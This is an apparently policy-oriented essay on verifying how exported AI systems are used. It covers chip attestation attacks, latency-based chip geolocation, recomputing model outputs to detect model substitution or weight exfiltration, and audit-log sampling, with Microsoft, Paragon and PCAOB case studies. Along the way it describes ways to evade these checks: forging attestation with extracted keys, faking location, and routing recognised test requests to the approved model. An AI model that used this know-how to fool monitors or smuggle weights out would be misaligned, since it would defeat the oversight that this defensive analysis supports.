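In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on those processors, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks Nvidia's attestation. Two related attacks earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on machines with an older type of memory. Schneier on Security calls TEE.fail cheap and simple.

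The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. It reports that AMD did not plan to provide mitigations, because its product is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel took the same position in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, AMD released updates for another flaw that requires physical access, even though it considered that flaw out of scope too.

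The chip makers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and whose customers mainly fear attacks through software. It suits an exported system badly when the operator owns the building, because the staff of the ministry that the supplier wants to check can open the server in private and take as long as they like. If they extracted the signing key from one processor, they could sign a reply with an approved measurement for a machine running other software. The supplier would find nothing wrong and send the weights key. An ordinary ministry might lack the skill to do this, but its country's intelligence service might have it.

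The same weakness puts the importer at risk when the supplier runs the service. A government that relies on confidential computing to stop an American cloud company from reading its letters also relies on that company's staff not to attack the hardware.

Some attacks on attestation don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack from a 2026 research paper that gives a malicious cloud host full access to the supposedly protected memory on AMD servers and lets it forge attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate. A supplier should therefore treat attestation as evidence that can suddenly become worthless, and have a plan for refusing keys to affected processors until the manufacturer fixes them.

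*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes that organisations vouch for machines as an additional safeguard. This could work well if a cloud company with good physical security vouches for a server it rents out. In the ministry's case, the organisation that runs the building is under suspicion, so a third party would have to vouch for the machine. That party would need a continuing check on the room, such as seals or cameras, because one visit would prove little about the following month.

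Apple's design accounts for physical attackers. Apple staff take high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch, and they check the hardware again when it reaches the data centre. Apple also prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who compromises one machine can't choose whose requests it receives. A supplier of exported AI systems could photograph and seal its servers in the same way, but spreading requests over many machines wouldn't be possible for a ministry with a single server.

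### Measuring distance by delay

The processor's reply doesn't include a trustworthy address, but the time it takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200,000 km/s

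If a signal travels at 200,000 kilometres per second, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply reveals little about where the chip is, since a busy network can delay a reply even from the next room.

Using several landmark servers gives a better estimate of a chip's location. A chip within 1,000 kilometres of one server and 600 kilometres of another must be where the circles around them overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine such measurements.

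Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an evader could add delay to hide a chip's location or use unusually fast links to make it appear somewhere else. The second trick works against estimates that assume normal network speeds. A checker can avoid it by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no link can exceed, but the estimate is then less precise: the 10-millisecond reply would place the chip anywhere within 1,500 kilometres. They also point out that someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements.

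*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low, even with honest landmarks. The method could show that a chip licensed for Singapore was not in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away. It would struggle to rule out the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, because the distance of about 25 kilometres from central Singapore adds only a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip. It also could not show that the ministry had moved its server across town to the security service.

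The check costs little by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. However, the check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip without power can't reply. A diverted shipment would go unnoticed until the chips failed to report from their destination.

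Signed replies can also expose fake hardware. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Such a replica could pass a serial-number check but could not sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then asking some chips for a signed reply.

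The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, has publicly called the location-tracking requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they put nothing in writing.

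On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it determines location partly from communication delays. This deployment largely establishes that the method can work when customers cooperate. It doesn't show how well the method works against a customer who has physical access to the chips and wants to deceive Nvidia, because anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could use it to answer challenges from anywhere.

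### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another way to check a system is to test its answers. A checker runs requests from the ministry's log through a trusted copy of the model and compares the results with the logged answers.

An exact comparison fails even when everybody is honest. Models pick each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. Computers also round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off and gave 80 different outputs.

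Their method removes most of the randomness by making the operator and the checker use the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The checker feeds the whole recorded answer through the model in one pass. At each position, it computes a score for every possible token i:

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

Here ℓ(i) is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and g(i) is noise generated from the shared seed. The checker would pick the token with the highest z. If the recorded token is t, its divergence is

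d = max z(i) − z(t)

If both sides picked the same token, d is zero. When the operator was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched, and d was usually small for the rest. A different model produces larger values more often, so the checker averages d over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect that an operator had compressed the weights to four bits each, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One of the ministry's 3,000-character letters would normally be long enough for this check. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the operator and the checker used different hardware, the method's standard version could not reliably detect a small rise in sampling temperature on one of the models. It detected the rise on all three when the hardware matched,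 so the contract should specify the checker's hardware.

As with damaged log records, the checker can examine a random sample of letters. If another model wrote 1% of the letters, a sample of 300 will very probably include at least one of them. But if the test wrongly flags 1% of honest letters, it will also flag about three honest letters in that sample, so the checker needs a stricter threshold or a second test before accusing anyone.

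Cryptographers can also prove mathematically that a given model produced an answer, but this is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, proving that the model wrote a 500-token letter would take about 15 days.

Sometimes the checker has only the text of the answers, without the seed. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for detecting, in this case, whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The checker, who has the advertised model's weights, measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The test then adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an unusual temperature, and counts the answers that still look abnormal.

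When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged an honest provider at most 6.9% of the time across 26 real services. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one AI chip.

The three weaker results all involved the previous release of the same model, and in one of them the test caught almost nothing. This matters for the ministry because an adapter from the contractor might change the model's writing even less than a new release does. A test that uses only the model's text is probably better at detecting replacement with a cheaper model than a subtle change to the original.

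A checker who lacks the model's weights can compare a service's answers with a stored statistical fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested this on 16 models, each posing as every other, for 240 pairs. With 250 requests per audit, the evidence against every impostor was stronger on average than the evidence against any honest service. The experiment covered only complete replacement, which is easier to detect than a 10% substitution.

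Recomputing a model's answers can also make it harder to steal its weights by hiding them in those answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a separate server recomputes outgoing text and measures how much hidden information it could carry. For one model, this slowed the theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a one-terabyte model through a service's answers would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

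All these checks require access to requests and answers, which the ministry won't want to send abroad. The ministry could let the supplier submit invented letters, but an administrator who recognised them could send them to the approved model and send everything else to a different model. A better option is to sample real letters on a checking machine inside the ministry and send out only the scores. The supplier could use attestation to confirm that this machine runs the agreed test, though the same doubts about physical access would apply.

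If the supplier runs the service, the ministry can't check answers by recomputing them, because the weights are secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the provider save hashed intermediate results for each answer. The customer then chooses some blocks of the calculation and recomputes them inside a protected area, where the weights stay hidden.

Recomputing tests only the sampled answers. If the ministry used the model for surveillance and left those requests out of the log, the remaining letters would all pass.

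### Whether these checks are back doors

Features that reassure the supplier can alarm the importing government. If the server needs a key from abroad at every restart, the supplier can stop the model by refusing to send one, and the supplier's government could order it to do so. The firmware that signs the replies comes from a foreign chip maker, and the ministry can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. Location checks reveal where a government keeps its computers. A country such as the United Arab Emirates, which is dispersing its data centres after a threat from Iran, might not want a foreign company to know that.

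IFP writes that most countries want American technology without depending on the United States, and that importers may see long-term partnerships as coercive. It proposes three ways to reassure them: data centres inside the importing country, confidential computing, and hardware and software toolkits that let governments evaluate American models themselves.

These proposals help most with privacy and quality. A data centre inside the country puts the letters under local jurisdiction, and an evaluation toolkit could reveal that a model performs badly in the local language. None of them removes the supplier's power to stop the system. IFP counts a provider's ability to revoke access as a security advantage, but an importer may see it as the back door. Confidential computing also relies on mostly American chip makers, which won't reassure a government that distrusts the United States more than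 it distrusts any particular company.

The parties can limit that power in the design. They might let the server keep the weights key for 90 days after each successful check, so that a dispute or a broken cable wouldn't stop the letters. The supplier would then have to accept that a system that failed a check could keep running for up to 90 days. Or they could split the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to run the model, and give one each to the supplier, the ministry and a neutral institution. Neither the supplier nor the ministry could then start or block the model alone.

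The ministry can also restrict the checks themselves. Its gateway could allow only challenges and replies of a fixed size and format, at agreed times, and keep a copy of each. This would leave little room to send letters abroad in the replies. These limits couldn't rule out a hidden function in the chip that waits for a particular signal. The ministry would face the same uncertainty with chips from China or any other country whose factories it can't inspect.

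## What happens when a foreign operator controls the evidence

The ministry can refuse the supplier's checks instead of limiting them. Suppose a newspaper reports that the ministry has used the model to sort activists' intercepted messages, which the licence forbids. The supplier cites the contract's inspection clause and asks for the use log. The ministry controls the building, the server and the log, so the supplier will mostly see what the ministry chooses to show it.

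### Refusal, delay and disconnection

If the ministry refuses to let the auditor in, the supplier can go to arbitration. An arbitrator can award damages but can't send anyone into a government building to retrieve a disk, and the case may take a year or more.

A partial answer is harder to object to. The ministry might withhold the use records as confidential and hand over every administration record. Those records would be genuine but would reveal nothing about the surveillance.

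Delay can destroy evidence without anyone deleting it on purpose. The ministry keeps the text of requests and drafts for 90 days. If the supplier asks about something that happened 60 days ago, the ministry only has to stall for a month, perhaps by asking for a translation of the inquiry and then for another date. A notice that suspends deletion helps only if the ministry obeys it. The supplier already holds signed hashes of the text, but it can't recover the text from them.

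The ministry can also disconnect the system from the supplier and report a network fault. If it holds the weights in a usable form, the model keeps working while the signed hashes stop arriving, and the supplier cannot tell from abroad whether the fault is real.

Refusing an inspection is suspicious, but most operators who refuse may still be honest. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 operators, 20 are breaking their licences. Half of those 20 refuse an inspection, and so do 5% of the honest operators, because of secrecy rules or overworked legal departments. That makes 10 refusals from guilty operators and 49 from honest ones, so only about one refusal in six comes from a guilty operator. A supplier that cut off everyone who refused would mostly punish honest customers.

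A contract that fixes the auditor, place and notice period in advance leaves honest operators with fewer reasons to refuse an audit. If only 1% of them still refused, about half of all refusals would come from guilty operators.

### Laws that forbid disclosure

An operator may reply that it would like to help but the law forbids it, and sometimes this is true.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The article doesn't directly stop a Chinese operator from sending a log to a private supplier. But American companies must produce their export records when BIS asks, so a log sent to an American supplier could reach BIS. A cautious operator would therefore seek approval first, and the article sets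 no deadline for the authorities to answer.

Claims based on state secrecy laws are usually harder to challenge, because an official decides what is secret and an outsider can't read the log to show that the official was wrong. These claims will often be sincere even when they are convenient for the operator, since a security service's use log would reveal whom the service is watching.

A log of privileged access records what named employees do at work, so in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation applies to it. An employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring, must tell staff about it, and may collect only the data its purpose requires. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Member states can add their own rules for workplaces.

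The regulation allows ordinary access logs, and its security duties practically require them. Continuous recording of screens or keystrokes is harder to justify, and sending the records outside the EU requires further safeguards. The ministry could replace each administrator's name with a code and keep the list matching codes to names. The supplier would see, for example, that administrator 4 copied the weights, and would ask for the name only after an incident.

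Privacy is therefore a weaker excuse than secrecy for withholding evidence. A ministry that cites privacy should be able to identify the protected fields and hand over the rest.

### What Microsoft could see of an Israeli customer

When the supplier runs the service, it already has many of the records. Microsoft's inquiries into the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud are a test of how much those records help.

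After press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft interviewed dozens of staff and hired an outside firm. In May 2025, it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The reviews did not cover software that customers run on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Microsoft conceded that it can't see how either is used.

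On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms prohibit this. On 15 August, the company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and its result differed from the first. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

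The reviewers never opened the customer's files. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He attributed this limit to the company's privacy commitments to customers. He also thanked the Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of those commitments.

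A business record such as a storage bill can give an investigator a reason to ask questions, but it can't show what the stored files contain. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites leaked documents that put Israeli military data on Azure's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes. At eight kilobytes a second, a common rate for telephone audio, that much storage could hold about 400 million hours of calls. So much data is hard to explain as office documents, but drone video would fill the same space, and it was unclear whether all of the data belonged to the unit in question.

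Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used them properly. Microsoft continued to supply other products and do cybersecurity work. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that Covington's factual findings did not change after September.

Much of the evidence may have left Europe by September. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft had helped the ministry move huge surveillance files from Europe to Israel in August. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the complaint includes internal screenshots from whistleblowers and alleges that the transfer began the day after the Guardian's report. It also alleges that Microsoft raised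 the limits on how much data the customer could move at once. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the transfer was the customer's choice, and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. The regulator was assessing the complaint in December 2025.

Moving all 11,500 terabytes in the eight days before the second review opened would have required an average of about 133 gigabits a second. Nobody has established that the customer did this, but the figure suggests why the limits would matter. Raising them is a privileged action by the supplier. A good record would include who requested the increase, who approved it and the reason given, and Microsoft could disclose all of this without opening any customer files. Microsoft's reply is reasonable for its own method, since billing records remain after a customer leaves, but it does not help a regulator who wants to examine the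 recordings.

Local staff can be another obstacle. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. In its summary, Microsoft doesn't mention the departure but promises to review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with a clearance from the customer's government may know what the customer is doing but be legally barred from telling their employer.

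The ministry's computing units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder. Those companies agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme designed to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft could stop its own services, but the customer could continue on other companies' systems, where Microsoft has no records.

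### The audit log of Paragon's spyware

An Italian dispute in 2025 is closer to the ministry's case, because the customer held the logs. The product, Graphite, is spyware that takes over phones, not an AI system. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Enabled Spyware 'Graphite' Used to Illegally Monitor Journalists and Activists in Italy* (2026) calls it AI-powered, but the Italian parliament's technical account describes no AI function. The case is still relevant because Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company, supplied and maintained the system while two Italian intelligence agencies ran it themselves. Their licence banned its use against journalists and human rights activists.

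On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp warned seven Italian users that spyware might have infected their phones. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated the case and published its findings in June.

COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) explains that Graphite keeps two sets of records on the customer's servers. A database holds what the spyware collected from each target, and an audit register lists every operation and access, including maintenance by the supplier, Paragon. Paragon told the committee that it couldn't see whom its customers targeted.

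COPASIR gives conflicting accounts of who can delete these records. In one chapter, it says the customer can erase material from the database but not from the audit register. In its conclusions, it says modern interception tools store data in databases that public bodies can't erase without the supplier's help. This matters because Italian law requires the agencies to destroy intercepted material. An empty database might therefore mean either that the agencies intercepted nothing or that they deleted the material as required, which leaves the audit register as the main evidence.

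On 7 May, committee members visited both agencies, searched the database and the register for Cancellato's number, and found nothing. They also found no authorisation to monitor him in the government's or prosecutors' files. COPASIR concluded that the Italian services had not used Graphite against him.

*Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025), by the digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, objects that the absence of a delete function on the screen doesn't prove that a log can't be altered. Anyone with enough access to the server could have changed it, and 96 days passed between the first news reports and the visit. The group wants an independent forensic analysis. COPASIR describes searching the records directly, but not copying the disks or comparing the register with a hash stored elsewhere. The search of the authorisation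 files is useful separate evidence, although an operation that nobody authorised would not appear in them.

Paragon publicly claimed it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against the journalist. Italy declined, and Italian intelligence sources quoted in Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing* called the proposed inspection of the logs "invasive" and said its scope, method and results would be impossible to verify. They argued that admitting a foreign private company would expose very sensitive material and damage the agencies' reputation with their foreign partners.

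The agencies had some reason to refuse, since the register would have listed their surveillance targets and they couldn't easily have checked what Paragon's engineers copied while looking for one number. But their refusal left the public with a search that depended on the agencies' own machines.

The parties disagree about how the contract ended. According to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*, Paragon claims it ended its Italian contracts because the authorities declined the check. Intelligence sources quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore deny that Paragon ended them unilaterally. They say both sides suspended the use of Graphite on 14 February and agreed on 12 April to sign a document ending the relationship without further claims. COPASIR reports the joint suspension and a later decision to end the contract, without making clear who made that decision.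 The document agreed on 12 April should settle much of the disagreement.

In March 2026, prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone. Citizen Lab regards this as validating its finding that the attacker used Graphite (*Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware*, 2026).

The committee's search may still have given the right answer. Paragon sells to many governments, and its contracts did not stop foreign customers from targeting Italian numbers. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* reports that prosecutors found no evidence linking the attack on Cancellato to Italy's domestic intelligence agency. The prosecutors also pointed out that his phone and two others were attacked in the early hours of 14 December 2024, and that the attacks might have been part of one campaign. The other two phones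 belonged to Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, activists at a sea rescue charity whom COPASIR confirmed the Italian services had monitored. Either a foreign customer attacked Cancellato on the same night by coincidence or arrangement, or the Italian records are incomplete. If an outsider had held a hash of the audit register from December 2024, investigators could at least have checked whether anyone had altered it since.

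A perfect log would not have settled whether the agencies broke the licence, because the dispute was about their motives. The agencies acknowledged monitoring Casarini and Caccia, but said they did so because of the men's possible links to irregular immigration, not because the men were human rights activists. A contract for an AI system could avoid this argument if it defined forbidden uses by the people or data involved, since an operator can always describe its motives differently.

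Investigators would have less evidence if the ministry misused a language model. The case came to light through WhatsApp's warning and the traces that spyware leaves on a victim's phone, but a model that sorts messages leaves no traces on anyone's phone. The committee also had a phone number to search for, whereas a supplier that suspects surveillance may not know which names or topics to look for among thousands of requests.

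### Sampling records that the operator supplies

Suppose the ministry relents and lets an auditor examine 100 randomly chosen records. If 2% of all the records are false, the probability that the sample contains at least one false record is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The 87% chance rests on the assumptions that the ministry's list of records is complete and that the auditor recognises every false record. But a false entry such as "routine restart, approved" may look exactly like a true one. The next table shows the chance when each assumption is relaxed.

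| Situation | Chance of finding at least one false record |
|---|---|
| Complete list; the auditor recognises every false record | 87% |
| Complete list; the auditor recognises one false record in four | 39% |
| The ministry first removes three-quarters of the false records; the auditor recognises the rest | About 40% |
| The ministry first removes all the false records | 0% |

In the middle two rows, a sample of about 400 records would bring the chance back to 87%. No sample is large enough to do this in the last row, or when the ministry never logged the event.

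Financial auditors deal with this by also testing in the other direction. They start from evidence outside the company's books, such as a supplier's invoice, and check whether the books contain it. In the ministry's case, an auditor could collect 100 letters that citizens received and look for each one in the use log. If 2% of letters were missing from the log, the sample would have the same 87% chance of including at least one of them. The Italian committee ran this kind of test on a single item when it searched for the number from WhatsApp's warning.

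This second test works only for events that leave evidence outside the operator's control. Letters and the supplier's own support sessions leave such evidence, but sorting intercepted messages may not. For support sessions, the supplier can compare its own records with the ministry's gateway log.

The auditor should also wait until the visit to choose which 100 records to check. If the ministry learns the choice a week earlier, it can write repair tickets and approvals to match. To show that the choice was fair, both sides could derive it from a number that neither controls, such as the result of that day's public lottery.

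### Inspecting chips and data centres abroad

The US government has to check far more machines than any supplier does. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million Nvidia H200 chips under the January 2026 rule on sales to China. They consider the licence conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies.

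An inspector checking 500 serial numbers a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to check a million chips once. The inspector would then know where each chip was on the day it was checked, but not who had used it. Tang and Tran's working group values location checks mainly as a way to decide where to send inspectors, because there are too many chips for regulators to monitor them all.

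Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies on data centres and exporters to investigate their own customers. These companies hold the records of a forbidden tenant's use and would lose business by reporting it. Even an honest operator may see only what looks like a small, ordinary customer if a Chinese developer spreads its work across several unconnected data centres.

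Tang and Tran described this evasion nine months before the rule. Several members of their working group thought that if a developer could split a job across about ten clusters, regulators might have to set monitoring thresholds ten times lower. That would reduce the rule's threshold from about 760 H200s to about 76, which would cover many more harmless customers. To connect the ten rentals, cloud companies would have to compare payment details, identities and access times across accounts. Someone would also have to combine records from different companies, possibly in ten countries with different privacy laws. Some members thought that well-chosen thresholds would still spare most researchers and businesses, whose work uses far less computing power.

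Under the rule, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse status under US export rules. Pressuring governments may be more effective than inspecting individual companies, because a host government can order a data centre to open its records. However, BIS would first need evidence that the government had tolerated evasion, and much of that evidence would be in the same closed records.

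### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

Since 2002, US law has required a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those audit firms are. China refused full access for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets, and the Board had no way to make Chinese audit firms hand over their working papers.

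In December 2020, the United States adopted a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the Board could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The law threatened around 200 Chinese companies. In August 2022, the two countries' regulators signed an agreement that let the Board choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete papers and interview staff. Its inspectors spent weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the Board announced it had obtained full access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined.

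The threat worked partly because it had a date and the ban would follow if inspectors couldn't get in, without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. The ban would also have hurt companies that mattered to the Chinese government. The settlement was only partial, since China could withdraw its cooperation later. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, also announced in August 2022 that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A company that gives up its American listing eventually takes its auditor's papers out of the Board's reach, much as a cloud customer can take its data to another provider.

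Few AI suppliers have leverage like this. A Chinese company could not easily replace American investors, but a ministry that needs help with letters can switch to an open-weight model.

### What each remedy can compel

A supplier can choose an arrangement before delivery that makes refusal costly or pointless. The table compares five of them.

| Remedy | What it can compel | How an operator can escape it | Sovereignty objection |
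|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier runs the service | Nothing from the operator, but the supplier already holds the administration and billing records and can stop the service | Move to another provider | A foreign company holds the state's data and can halt a public service |
| Supplier withholds updates | Gradual pressure to open the records | Keep the old version, or pay someone else to maintain it | A foreign company leaves citizens with outdated or unsafe software |
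| Licence expires unless renewed | An inspection before each renewal, if the software really stops working | Defeat the technical lock, or ignore a lock that exists only on paper | The supplier has a switch that can turn off a government system |
| Neutral auditor | Nothing by itself; it removes some reasons for refusing | Reject the auditor, or plead secrecy | Outsiders still enter a government building |
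| Agreement between governments | Access despite secrecy laws, backed by trade or diplomatic pressure | Withdraw from the agreement | The stronger country sets the terms |

A supplier that runs the service has the best records, and the Microsoft case suggests that these records can be enough to justify cutting off a customer. But a government worried about foreign control will like this arrangement least. Tang and Tran warn that stricter checks on customers give countries a reason to build their own computing capacity. Each added layer of monitoring may shorten the period in which American companies have any influence.

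Withholding updates is a weak way to obtain old records, because the ministry loses little at first and may have deleted the text the supplier wanted by the time it needs a newer model. An expiring licence works faster. If the key to the weights lasts 90 days, for example, the ministry has at most that long to admit the auditor before it loses access to the model. However, physical attacks on the server's hardware could defeat this control, and many buyers would refuse it. Tang and Tran note that Nvidia stresses that its location software is not a "kill switch" and can't disable a chip. The company evidently expects customers to worry about remote shutdown.

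A neutral auditor might have helped in Italy, where the agencies objected to a foreign company with a stake in the result. An Italian forensic expert with a security clearance could have copied the audit register, checked it for changes and answered one question about one phone number, without showing anyone the other targets. Paragon could have explained the log format and reviewed the expert's method in advance. Outsiders would still have wondered how independent an expert with an Italian clearance could be. A team of two experts, one chosen by each side and both bound to secrecy, would ease some of that concern if the importing government agreed to clear the company's expert.

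Only an agreement between governments can remove a genuine legal obstacle, because the state that classifies a log can also permit its disclosure. Such agreements can take a long time, as in the auditors' dispute, where 20 years passed between the American law of 2002 and the first full inspections. A government is also unlikely to spend diplomatic effort on one ministry's letters, so this remedy suits large data centres and the most capable models better than ordinary exports.

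If the ministry downloaded an open-weight model, the first three remedies would have no effect. No supplier would run the service, the ministry could obtain updates from anyone, and its licence would probably never expire. A neutral auditor would have no contract to rely on, so only the ministry's own government could order it to open the log.
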